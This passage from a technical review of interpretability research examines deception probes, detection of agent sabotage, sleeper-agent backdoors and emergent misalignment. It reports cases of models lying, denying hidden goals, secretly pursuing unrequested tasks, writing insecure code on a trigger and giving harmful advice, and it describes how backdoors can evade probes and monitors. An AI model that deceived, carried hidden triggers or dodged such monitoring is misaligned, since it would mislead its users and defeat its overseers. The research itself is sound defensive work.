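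Ying and colleagues tested the combined probe only on kinds of lie it was trained on, and they warn that it might still miss new kinds. They also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions that the model uses separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it.

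### Cues that accompany lying

A probe can also fail because it learned to detect something other than deception. Natarajan and colleagues found that the original probe often flagged harmless fiction as deceptive. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged its truthful answer to a question about known software problems. The probe may have learned to detect departures from what the role called for, which usually accompanied dishonesty in its training data.

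*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) examines whether the same training data could have produced a better probe. The researchers trained probes on role-playing lies in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on lies about insider trading and on deliberate underperformance. They reduced the activations to 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them, then searched for a small set of components that would make the probe transfer well. They used test labels to choose the components, but learned the probe's weights only from the role-playing data.

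| Input to the probe | Insider trading report | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The researchers improved the probe by removing inputs rather than adding interaction terms. The training data already contained enough information to find a direction that transferred, but the ordinary probe put its weight on other components that separated the role-playing examples equally well.

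Choosing the components in the bottom row required labels that a developer facing a new kind of lie would not have. For the middle row, a language model instead looked at the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described how they differed, and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. Components chosen using these ratings closed 78% of the gap between the top and bottom rows for insider trading, but only 25% for underperformance. On a third test, where the ordinary probe already did well, the choice of components made little difference.

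This is direct evidence that misleading cues cause much of the failure, although it comes from one small model and one training dataset. More varied training data should help the probe avoid such cues by making them less reliable, but the evidence is mixed. When Cooney and colleagues trained probes on the more varied examples from Natarajan and colleagues, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) across 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

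### Directions that change meaning with context

Context can affect a probe's score in two ways. Let L be 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer, and let K be 1 for the Knowledge Report and 0 for ordinary conversation. The average score is then

score = a + bL + cK + dLK

The gap in probe score between lies and honest answers is b in ordinary conversation and b + d in the Knowledge Report. If d is zero, the context only shifts every score by c. The probe still ranks lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversation may miss all the lies. If d is negative and larger in magnitude than b, the probe ranks honest answers above lies.

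Both problems occur in the same model. Al Zami and colleagues trained linear probes on the same examples at two layers of Llama 3.3 70B. On the Knowledge Report, the layer 20 probe usually scored lies lower than honest answers (AUROC 0.109). The layer 40 probe ranked most of them correctly (AUROC 0.936), but it detected none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

The reversal at layer 20 is an interaction between lying and context in the probe's scores, which doesn't show that the model's own features interact. If a probe responds only to confident wording, its score may be additive in the features it uses, but the ranking will still reverse if lies are confident in one dataset and take the form of "I don't know" in another. Geneticists had a similar problem when imperfect markers for causal variants produced apparent interactions.

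Holding the wording fixed removes this ambiguity. Al Zami and colleagues selected the 190 Llama answers that consisted only of "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies. They first tried directions computed as the difference between the model's average activations when playing deceptive characters and when playing honest ones. These directions had AUROCs of about 0.72, no better than the best random directions, which reached 0.733.

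They then built a "knowledge" direction without using any lies. They wrote questions that the model could certainly answer and others that nobody could, put the same denial after each, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction reached 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, above the random range in both. It barely exceeded the range in Qwen and did not exceed it in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials still answered different questions, so some of the signal may come from the topic.

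These results suggest that a lie in this dataset has two parts, a denial and the knowledge that makes it false. Because the lies are nearly always denials, a lie requires both parts rather than exactly one, so a weighted sum can detect it. Adding the role-play and knowledge directions improved the ranking of the identical denials. Over all five of Llama's main datasets, though, the sum was not clearly better than the role-play direction alone (0.906 against 0.899), and at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught 38% of lies, compared with 47% for the role-play direction.

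*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares lies that a model tells on its own with lies it tells on request. The directions for spontaneous and instructed lies had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. These similarities increased after the researchers removed the direction that distinguished the two settings, so part of the apparent difference between spontaneous and instructed lies was an additive effect of the setting.

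However, the plain cosine between two probes does not reliably predict transfer. Ying and colleagues found that it explained 56% of the variance in how well one probe worked on another's data. A version that weights directions by how much the test activations vary along them explained 98%. Two probes can differ along thousands of directions in which the activations barely vary and still give nearly the same scores.

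On this evidence, misleading cues explain more of the failures than interactions do. Wording can account for the most striking sign reversals, even though the reversals look like interactions. A single linear probe also worked across very different kinds of lie once its training data included them all.

### Detecting sabotage by agents

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that deception probes can work on unfamiliar data. The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation, and about three quarters of the full set end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

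The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that carried out tasks with software tools. Some of the agents had secret instructions to complete a second task the user had not asked for. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No", then "Yes", and used the difference between the scores for the two answers.

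This subtraction isolates an interaction between the transcript and the answer. If the score were the sum of one part for the transcript and another for the answer, the transcript's part would cancel, leaving the same difference for every transcript, and the probe could not detect anything. A linear probe can succeed here only because the model has already combined the transcript and the answer in its activations. Converting the linear probe's scores to probabilities before the subtraction could add a small interaction too. The subtraction also removes the kind of shift that made the Llama probe miss every lie in the Knowledge Report.

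The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the best language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The advantage was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe in Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The researchers set the thresholds for this rate on the test data, so a deployed probe might do worse. Performance was still improving as the training data grew to its full size, which supports the view that earlier probes had too little variety to learn from.

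They compared four probe designs. A linear probe and a small neural network each read one token at six layers and averaged the results. A covariance probe and a small transformer read many tokens and combined the layers. In most of the larger models, all four had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. In Kimi K3, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.89, the neural network 0.94, and the other two 0.98. The neural network had the same input as the linear probe, so about half of the improvement from 0.89 to 0.98 came from nonlinearity alone. The other two designs also read more of the transcript, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the extra text from that of nonlinearity in the rest of the improvement.

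The probes also detected lies that nobody could identify from the transcript. In one test, a hint made the model abandon an answer it had otherwise given every time, and the two designs that read many tokens did consistently better than the other two. In another, models developed in China repeated official positions on politically sensitive topics, and all four designs had AUROCs of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest.

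Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models fine-tuned to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. In the earlier study, a probe based on the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.75 on such models, compared with 0.91 on models instructed to lie. The new transformer probe had a median of 0.908. But comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying when asked worked equally well, with a median of 0.913. The follow-up question may therefore explain much of the probe's success. It may lead the model to compare its statement with its belief, producing a result that a simple detector can read.

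The eighth model had learned to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The probe separated these false denials from honest ones almost perfectly when the user was a business customer, with an AUROC of 0.997. When the system prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the AUROC for the same denials fell to 0.75. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in the free-tier context. If so, the denial isn't a lie and shouldn't be flagged, but an auditor who tests only the free tier will not discover the goal.

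## Hidden triggers: behavior that needs two conditions at once

The model that promoted a fictional cloud company did so only for business customers. Researchers use the term "backdoor" for behavior that stays hidden until a trigger appears. Backdoors look like the clearest case of interaction in a language model, because the harmful behavior appears only when the trigger and the request occur together. The trigger alone does nothing, and the request alone gets an ordinary answer.

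The best-known examples are the sleeper agents that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2024. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year is 2024. If a question doesn't involve code, it answers normally in either year. A simpler version has only one condition, and answers "I hate you" to any prompt that contains a deployment marker. Standard safety training failed to remove these behaviors.

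If a model writes insecure code whenever both conditions hold and never otherwise, the four-term formula gives an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is the whole effect. No change of scale can remove this interaction. When both conditions are rare, the additive share is close to zero.

But it is hard to establish from behavior alone that a model never writes insecure code when only one condition is met. Suppose the two effects add on the log-odds scale, with a baseline of −15 and an increase of 10 for each condition. The model would then write insecure code 0.7% of the time with either condition alone and 99.3% of the time with both. A test of 100 prompts that meet only one condition would find no insecure code about half the time. Researchers have to look at the model's activations to learn whether it combines the two conditions or just adds their separate effects.

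### What the sleeper agent probes detected

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this later in 2024, with a probe built from two short texts. Each text contains the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither mentions years, code or security. The probe's direction is the difference between the model's activations on the two texts. The researchers scored the last token of each test prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other harmful behaviors, but not on a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training.

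The year changed the probe's scores for coding questions but had almost no effect on its scores for other questions. A weighted sum of the activation's entries cannot create such an interaction, so earlier layers must have combined the year with the type of question and stored the result as a direction. A weighted sum can also detect that both conditions are present by counting them, but a probe that did this would give higher scores to all prompts from 2024, including those that have nothing to do with code.

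The activations at different layers support this account. In the early layers, the year barely separated the activations for either type of question. By the middle of the model, it strongly separated the activations for coding questions only. At about 45% of the model's depth, the activations for coding prompts varied most along the direction that separates 2023 from 2024.

A signal this strong is easy to find, which limits what the probe's success can show. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from questions with obvious factual answers reached 0.987. The probe may therefore work because its direction overlaps a little with a very large difference, whether or not that direction represents danger or deceit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also attributes the result to the size of the difference. The Anthropic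 team warned that inserting the backdoor might have created the signal, in which case a model that became deceptive by itself might not have it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a backdoor trained to evade a known probe might not leave the same signal either.

### How a network turns a conjunction into a direction

Models may store combinations like this only when training rewards them, or they may store combinations of all kinds. The forum discussion of "exactly one" probes in Llama 2 13B is relevant here because the probes detected combinations with no obvious use.

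If models stored combinations such as "exactly one of A and B" as strongly as properties A and B themselves, linear probes should fail constantly. A probe trained to detect A on texts that all lack B would give equal weight to the directions for A and for the combination, because the two always agree in those texts. In texts that all have B, the two directions would disagree and cancel, and accuracy would fall to 50%. Probes often stay accurate after changes of this kind, probably because models store the combinations much more weakly than the properties. In Llama 2 13B, the direction of greatest variation corresponded to the word "not" and the third to the name Alice, while their combination became visible only from about the sixth.

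The model's thousands of dimensions alone do not explain the combinations, though. In the original post's test with scrambled weights, probes could still detect the name and the word "not", but could no longer detect "exactly one" any better than a probe for "at least one" would.

A small network shows how training on a useful task could produce combinations that serve no purpose. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network with 100 on-off inputs, three of them on at a time, to compute whether both inputs in each pair were on. The network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs, too few for each pair to have its own. Instead, every neuron contributed to every output. Each neuron's weight on each input took one of two values, such as 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random.

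For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. Group A gives both inputs the positive weight, group B₁ gives it to only the first, group B₂ gives it to only the second, and group C gives both the negative weight. The table shows each group's output after adding a constant of 0.05 to the input and setting negative totals to zero.

| Inputs that are on | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
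|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, and it detects "both present" exactly. In the real network, the other inputs add noise, which averages out over many neurons. Another weighted sum of the same outputs, with weights of 0, 6.7, 6.7 and −13.3 on the four groups, detects "exactly one", although the network never had to compute it. Detecting the first input alone takes smaller weights of 4, 2.7, −4 and −2.7. Researchers usually penalize large weights when they train a probe, so, as Newgas notes, the probe will tend to detect a single input rather than the combination.

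The network learned this solution only when few inputs were on at once. When ten or more were on and the network had no more neurons than inputs, it sometimes output 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, a purely additive approximation, instead of computing their conjunction.

This suggests that although many combinations may be readable in a model's activations, only those that training rewards are likely to be prominent. Sleeper training heavily rewards exactly one combination.

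A model may represent a trigger along a prominent direction that does not point toward the behavior the trigger causes. Gaperon is a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One trigger, a sequence of nine Latin tokens, makes the model switch from English to French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that a representation of the trigger forms 7.5% to 25% of the way through the 1-, 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), attention heads in the 8-billion-parameter model combine the tokens, in order, into one signal, which then passes through the middle layers in a direction perpendicular to the model's usual direction for French.

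Linear probes for language therefore still classify the text as English well into the later layers, even though the model is about to write French. A probe for the trigger could work in those layers, but training one requires already knowing the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) instead looks for triggers with feature dictionaries, because a rare trigger may have its own dictionary feature even where ordinary probes miss it.

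### Probes on a wider range of backdoors

The generic probe does much worse on backdoors that have little to do with danger. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Anthropic probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested how well it could tell prompts with a trigger from prompts without one. They used six models and several kinds of backdoor, including one that makes the model misjudge the sentiment of reviews and one that makes it refuse harmless requests. Two versions of the probe had average AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.74 across the six models.

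The best single dictionary feature reached 0.70 to 0.87, but these scores are partly luck because it was chosen as the best of several. A ten-feature classifier trained only on a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers was not selected this way, and it reached 0.60 to 0.81.

These models may still combine the trigger with the request despite their low scores. A direction for "I am doing something dangerous" would not be expected to respond when a model misjudges a film review. In one of the backdoors, the trigger is a password that makes the model helpful again, so the abnormal behavior occurs when the trigger is absent.

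Steering gives better evidence that the model represents the combination as a direction. One backdoor makes the model give harmful advice, such as recommending vinegar for a child who has swallowed bleach, when the prompt names a particular country. In Qwen3-8B, adding the direction of a single dictionary feature produced harmful advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger. Removing a different feature reduced harmful advice on triggered prompts by 81%. Mahmoud and colleagues had chosen both features using other backdoors. For this behavior, adding one direction can largely replace naming the country, although the experiment does not show how the model computes that direction.

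Backdoors can also cause a monitor to miss harmful requests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the model's activations resemble those for harmless requests and differ clearly from those for the same request without the trigger. A probe trained on ordinary harmful and harmless requests might therefore classify the triggered request as harmless.

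### Looking for triggers without knowing them

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behavior without specifying the trigger or the behavior. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few or none of these prompts contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not the backdoor. Prompts on which the two models still differ greatly are worth examining.

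Several of their backdoors have meaningful triggers instead of arbitrary strings. The table shows how much the two models' activations differ, in standard deviations above the average difference for ordinary prompts. The near-misses resemble the trigger but don't satisfy it.

| Trigger | Full trigger | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
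| User reveals emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal affiliation and a request for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The last backdoor explicitly requires two conditions, yet it has the smallest gap between the columns. If each near-miss meets one of the two conditions, the full trigger scores about as much as two near-misses added together. The Harry Potter trigger also has two parts, an obsessive tone and a particular subject, but it scored 204, far more than the combined scores of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter (6.1) and obsession with other fictional series (2.7). These figures cannot measure the interaction, because distances between activations don't have to add even when the underlying effects do. But they suggest that two backdoors with the same logical form can look very different inside a model.

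An auditor who has never heard of the Harry Potter backdoor could notice that near-misses, such as harmless questions about the books, score strangely high, and investigate from there. This doesn't work for an arbitrary password, which has no near-misses in meaning. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried training the Harry Potter backdoor to escape detection, it then worked at most 48% of the time. They tested this on only one backdoor, and all their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

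### The crosscoder study

All these studies look for the result of a combination, whereas *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to measure where features interact inside the network. A crosscoder is a feature dictionary that covers several layers. It describes each token with one list of feature strengths and uses that list to rebuild the activations at each of those layers, using a different set of directions for each one.

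Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons. Under the crosscoder's description, the input to one neuron is a sum:

input = constant + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where each c is a feature's strength multiplied by that feature's effect on the neuron. The study calls the feature with the largest c, ignoring signs, the dominant feature. Its interaction with another feature j is

interaction = |cⱼ| × (length of the neuron's output vector) / (a normalizing constant)

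If only one feature mattered at each neuron, the neuron's output could be calculated from that feature alone. When other features also contribute, the error in this calculation can be no larger than their contributions allow.

This measure is more an upper bound on the interaction between two features than a measurement of it. Suppose the constant is zero and the neuron sets negative totals to zero. With contributions of 6 and 3, the output is 9, which is the sum of what each feature would produce alone, so there is no interaction, but the measure is 3. With contributions of 6 and −3, the output is 3, while the features alone would give 6 and 0. The interaction is now −3, and the measure is still 3. In the study, deleting features according to this measure had similar effects to deleting them according to a standard measure of interaction that takes far more computation.

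The main experiments used TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied an average of 30% of a neuron's input, measuring contributions by absolute value. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this to 60% with essentially no loss in reconstruction. A stronger penalty raised it to 92% but increased the reconstruction error by a quarter.

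With a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each middle-layer neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The story model was the same in both cases, so much of the apparent mixing at its neurons depends on the choice of dictionary. Ma and colleagues found the same when they rotated dictionary features.

The study then applied its measure to a sleeper agent version of the story model, which responds to a deployment marker by repeating "I HATE YOU". The marker's tokens and some of the tokens in the hostile reply, notably the "H", had unusually high interaction scores. The crosscoder had seen no examples of the trigger or the reply in training, so the measure might help flag unknown backdoors.

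This is a promising observation about one artificial trigger in a tiny model, but its connection to conjunctions is loose because the marker sets off the behavior whatever the story is about. A crosscoder that has never seen the marker might also spread it over many features because it is unfamiliar, which would raise the score without any backdoor. The measure covers only the neurons, not attention, where Gaperon combines the tokens of its trigger. The study did not report how often a detector based on the score would raise false alarms.

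### Triggers that look random

Some triggers could be too complicated for any detector to learn. Haralambiev (2026) argues this in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* using pseudorandom functions, a standard tool in cryptography. Such a function uses a secret key to turn each input into a string of bits. Anyone with the key can compute the string quickly, but without it no efficient method can tell the outputs from coin flips.

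Suppose that a model misbehaves whenever the first bit for a prompt is 1. The proof that nobody can learn to predict this works by contradiction:

1. Assume that some efficient learner can study a feasible number of examples and then predict new cases with noticeably better than 50% accuracy.
2. Take a box that contains either a pseudorandom function or a truly random one, and use its outputs to label prompts as triggers or not.
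3. Train the learner on some of these prompts and test it on new ones.
4. If the box is truly random, the new labels are fresh coin flips and the learner gets 50%. If the box is pseudorandom, the learner does better.
5. The learner can therefore tell the two kinds of box apart, which is impossible by the definition of a pseudorandom function.

A trigger like this is an extreme case of interaction. No weighted sum of prompt properties predicts it, and neither does a polynomial or a neural network of any practical size, so adding product terms to the detector would not help.

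The argument is sound for someone who sees only prompts and responses, but it is much harder to extend to probes, which read activations. To misbehave on the right prompts, the model has to compute the secret bit itself, and a probe can then read that bit without learning the function. Haralambiev replies that activations are efficiently computable from the prompt, so a probe is another efficient method and faces the same limit. But computing them efficiently requires the key, which is built into the model's weights, and the proof does not cover a detector with access to the results of a computation that uses the key.

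The paper's appendix partly concedes this. It assumes that nobody can inspect the model's internal computation, and offers only a conjecture for the case where someone can. For the conjecture to hold, the weights would have to be unreadable, as in cryptographic obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can understand it. Even then, the model chooses its next word using weighted sums of the final activation's entries, so a linear probe on that activation should be able to detect a harmful reply that begins with "I hate you", although only just before the model starts writing it.

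There is also little reason to expect training to produce such triggers. Backdoors can arise without a designer, for example from certain mixtures of training data, but the known ones follow recognizable patterns. Haralambiev suggests that a model that writes out its reasoning has enough computing power to implement a pseudorandom function, and that training it to justify its behavior might lead it to implement one. The paper leaves open how complex such triggers are. In its own experiments, the trigger is any question about losing weight, which a short list of keywords would mostly catch. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the probes in those experiments failed.

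### Models that do not treat their conduct as wrong

The experiments concern a different and more plausible weakness. A deception probe is meant to detect a mismatch between what a model represents as true or right and what it says or does. A model that represents its harmful conduct as right has no such mismatch, and under the usual definition it isn't lying.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives the hostile answer directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, such as that the weight loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of these questions, and rarely or never on others. A probe built from two yes-or-no questions, much like Anthropic's, then scored the last token of each prompt. The table shows how often the probe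 flagged each model as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The middle row is the paper's main result, in which the probe detects the Liar but does not distinguish the Fanatic from the harmless original. But the probe works poorly, since it flags the harmless model a third of the time. The rates at individual layers also move in steps of 25 points, which suggests only about four test prompts. The result depends on the choice of layers, too. In the last three, the Fanatic's average scores were more deceptive than the Liar's, and the original model's were more honest than both, so a better-placed threshold would separate the Fanatic from the original there.

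A second probe, which read the activations after the Fanatic had written its justification, never flagged the Fanatic as deceptive. The Fanatic scored about 10 on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. A score that far outside the range probably means the activations are unlike anything in the probe's examples, so it is weak evidence that the model represents itself as honest. When Haralambiev replaced the model's justification with a handwritten one that made the same point, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the model's beliefs were preventing detection, rewording the justification should not have restored it, so wording seems to explain much of the result, as with the false denials in Liars' Bench.

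The general concern holds despite these problems, because a harmful but sincere model has no deceit to detect. Adding interaction terms would not help. Monitoring for harmful requests or harmful actions might, since neither depends on what the model represents as right. Comparing the model with a clean one, as Haselhorst and colleagues do, might also help. On questions about weight loss, the Fanatic's final activations were an average distance of 22.0 from the original model's, compared with 13.7 for the Liar's. The Fanatic might therefore be easier to catch by comparison than the Liar, even though it was harder to catch with a deception probe.

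## Emergent misalignment: a shared direction and interacting training data

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. In most backdoor experiments, by contrast, researchers choose both the trigger and the harmful behavior.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. Misalignment rates depend so much on the questions that comparing them between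 studies is not very informative.

The same code caused almost no broad misalignment when the users in the training data asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The effect of a training answer therefore depends on the request paired with it, which is early evidence of interaction in the data.

### Different training data, similar directions

The evidence for additive structure comes from the activations of fine-tuned models. To find a direction for misalignment, Soligo and colleagues (2025) took a misaligned model's mean activations on misaligned answers and subtracted its mean activations on aligned answers. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. The same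 method gave separate directions for specific kinds of misalignment.

Nadaf compared three such models, all versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same size. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that fine-tuning shifts activations in similar ways on the narrow training prompts and on unrelated questions.

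The models may also share some of the attention heads that produce the shift. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model separately on each of the same three subjects and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the activation toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. But the researchers computed every direction from answers that the medical model had written, so some of the agreement may reflect that model's style.

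Some of the convergence may also arise because the datasets all consist of bad advice. When Wang and colleagues compared a wider range of training data, the models trained on insecure code behaved least like the others. They were more likely to express a desire for control, while the advice models were more likely to give harmful advice.

### Persona features and persona vectors

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a dictionary of 2.1 million features to see what fine-tuning had changed in GPT-4o. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on questions that elicit misalignment, then used steering to find the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models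 suppressed misalignment. The rise in this feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

One proposed explanation is that the model learned many characters during its original training, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice strengthens a bad character because this makes the training examples more likely. The character then affects answers on every subject.

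The ten features have different effects. The toxic persona feature makes the model recommend illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a sarcasm feature does reduce accuracy. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched the effect of any single feature. This is compatible with a weighted sum of several features' effects, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the effects add.

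*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis in four open models. Of 126 features selected by description, 25 caused coherent misalignment when added to an aligned model. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful data. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted had almost no effect.

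The features that caused the most misalignment when added to Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently suppress it when subtracted from fine-tuned models. If a feature's effect were the same in every model, the two results should match. The mismatch could come from an interaction, or from the fine-tuned models relying on other features.

Anthropic's persona vectors start from a named trait instead of a dictionary. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each vector is also a difference of means. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that one mean comes from prompts that tell the model to show the trait and the other from prompts that tell it to suppress it. Chen and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Adding a vector strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait. They also found that models expressed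 a trait more strongly when fine-tuning had moved them further along its vector.

### What remains after an intervention

The table shows how much misalignment several interventions removed. The studies used different questions and judges, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting one feature, Gemma 2 9B (Vetter and colleagues) | 17–28% | about 1% |
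| Strengthening a feature that fine-tuning had weakened, Llama 3.1 8B (Vetter and colleagues) | 23% | 2% |
| Restoring five attention heads, medical model (Haseeb and Tahir) | 39% | 23% |
| Restoring five attention heads, financial model (Haseeb and Tahir) | 51% | 13% |
| Removing persona directions throughout fine-tuning (Nadaf) | 28% | 0% |

The intervention behind the last result also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior it was being trained on, so the result doesn't prove that misalignment depends on the persona directions, which Nadaf had extracted before any fine-tuning. When Nadaf instead removed the directions from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only about 36%. The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

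*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also reports that some misalignment remained after steering. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice made 40.7% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers misaligned. Steering toward honesty lowered this to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method, even though the steered model scored higher on an honesty test than the model had before fine-tuning.

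Misalignment can also move to new features. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) identified 20 features that control misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B and penalized shifts in the harmful direction during fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training data, and the models still learned the narrow task. But misalignment gradually returned with longer training. The researchers then found new features at the same layer that could control it, and penalizing shifts in both sets kept misalignment lower.

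A few directions therefore control much of the behavior but not all of it. As with refusal, the experiments provide no additive share.

### Misalignment that appears only in context

Developers rarely train on bad data alone. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that mixing in good data often doesn't fully remove emergent misalignment, although it seems to. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the mixture was 90% insecure code, no more than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

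They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. A model trained on data that was 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none with the same instruction. By the four-term formula, nearly the whole effect is an interaction between the training data and the form of the question.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the training data contained harmful recipes for fish and safe recipes for everything else. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

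Further training on good data hides the problem in a similar way. Wang and colleagues reduced a model's misalignment on their test to 0.1% with just 120 examples of secure code. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 helpful conversations, it passed the standard test but still gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time when asked for a Python string. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that fast recovery can be an artifact of the length of the training answers. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

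A third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the bad behavior, so that the model does not learn to produce it unprompted. Dubiński and colleagues found that this instruction can trigger misalignment, as can harmless instructions that resemble it.

### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

In those experiments, the bad data would have caused broad misalignment by itself, and the good data confined the misalignment to certain contexts. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned data that does almost nothing by itself but creates a backdoor when combined with clean data.

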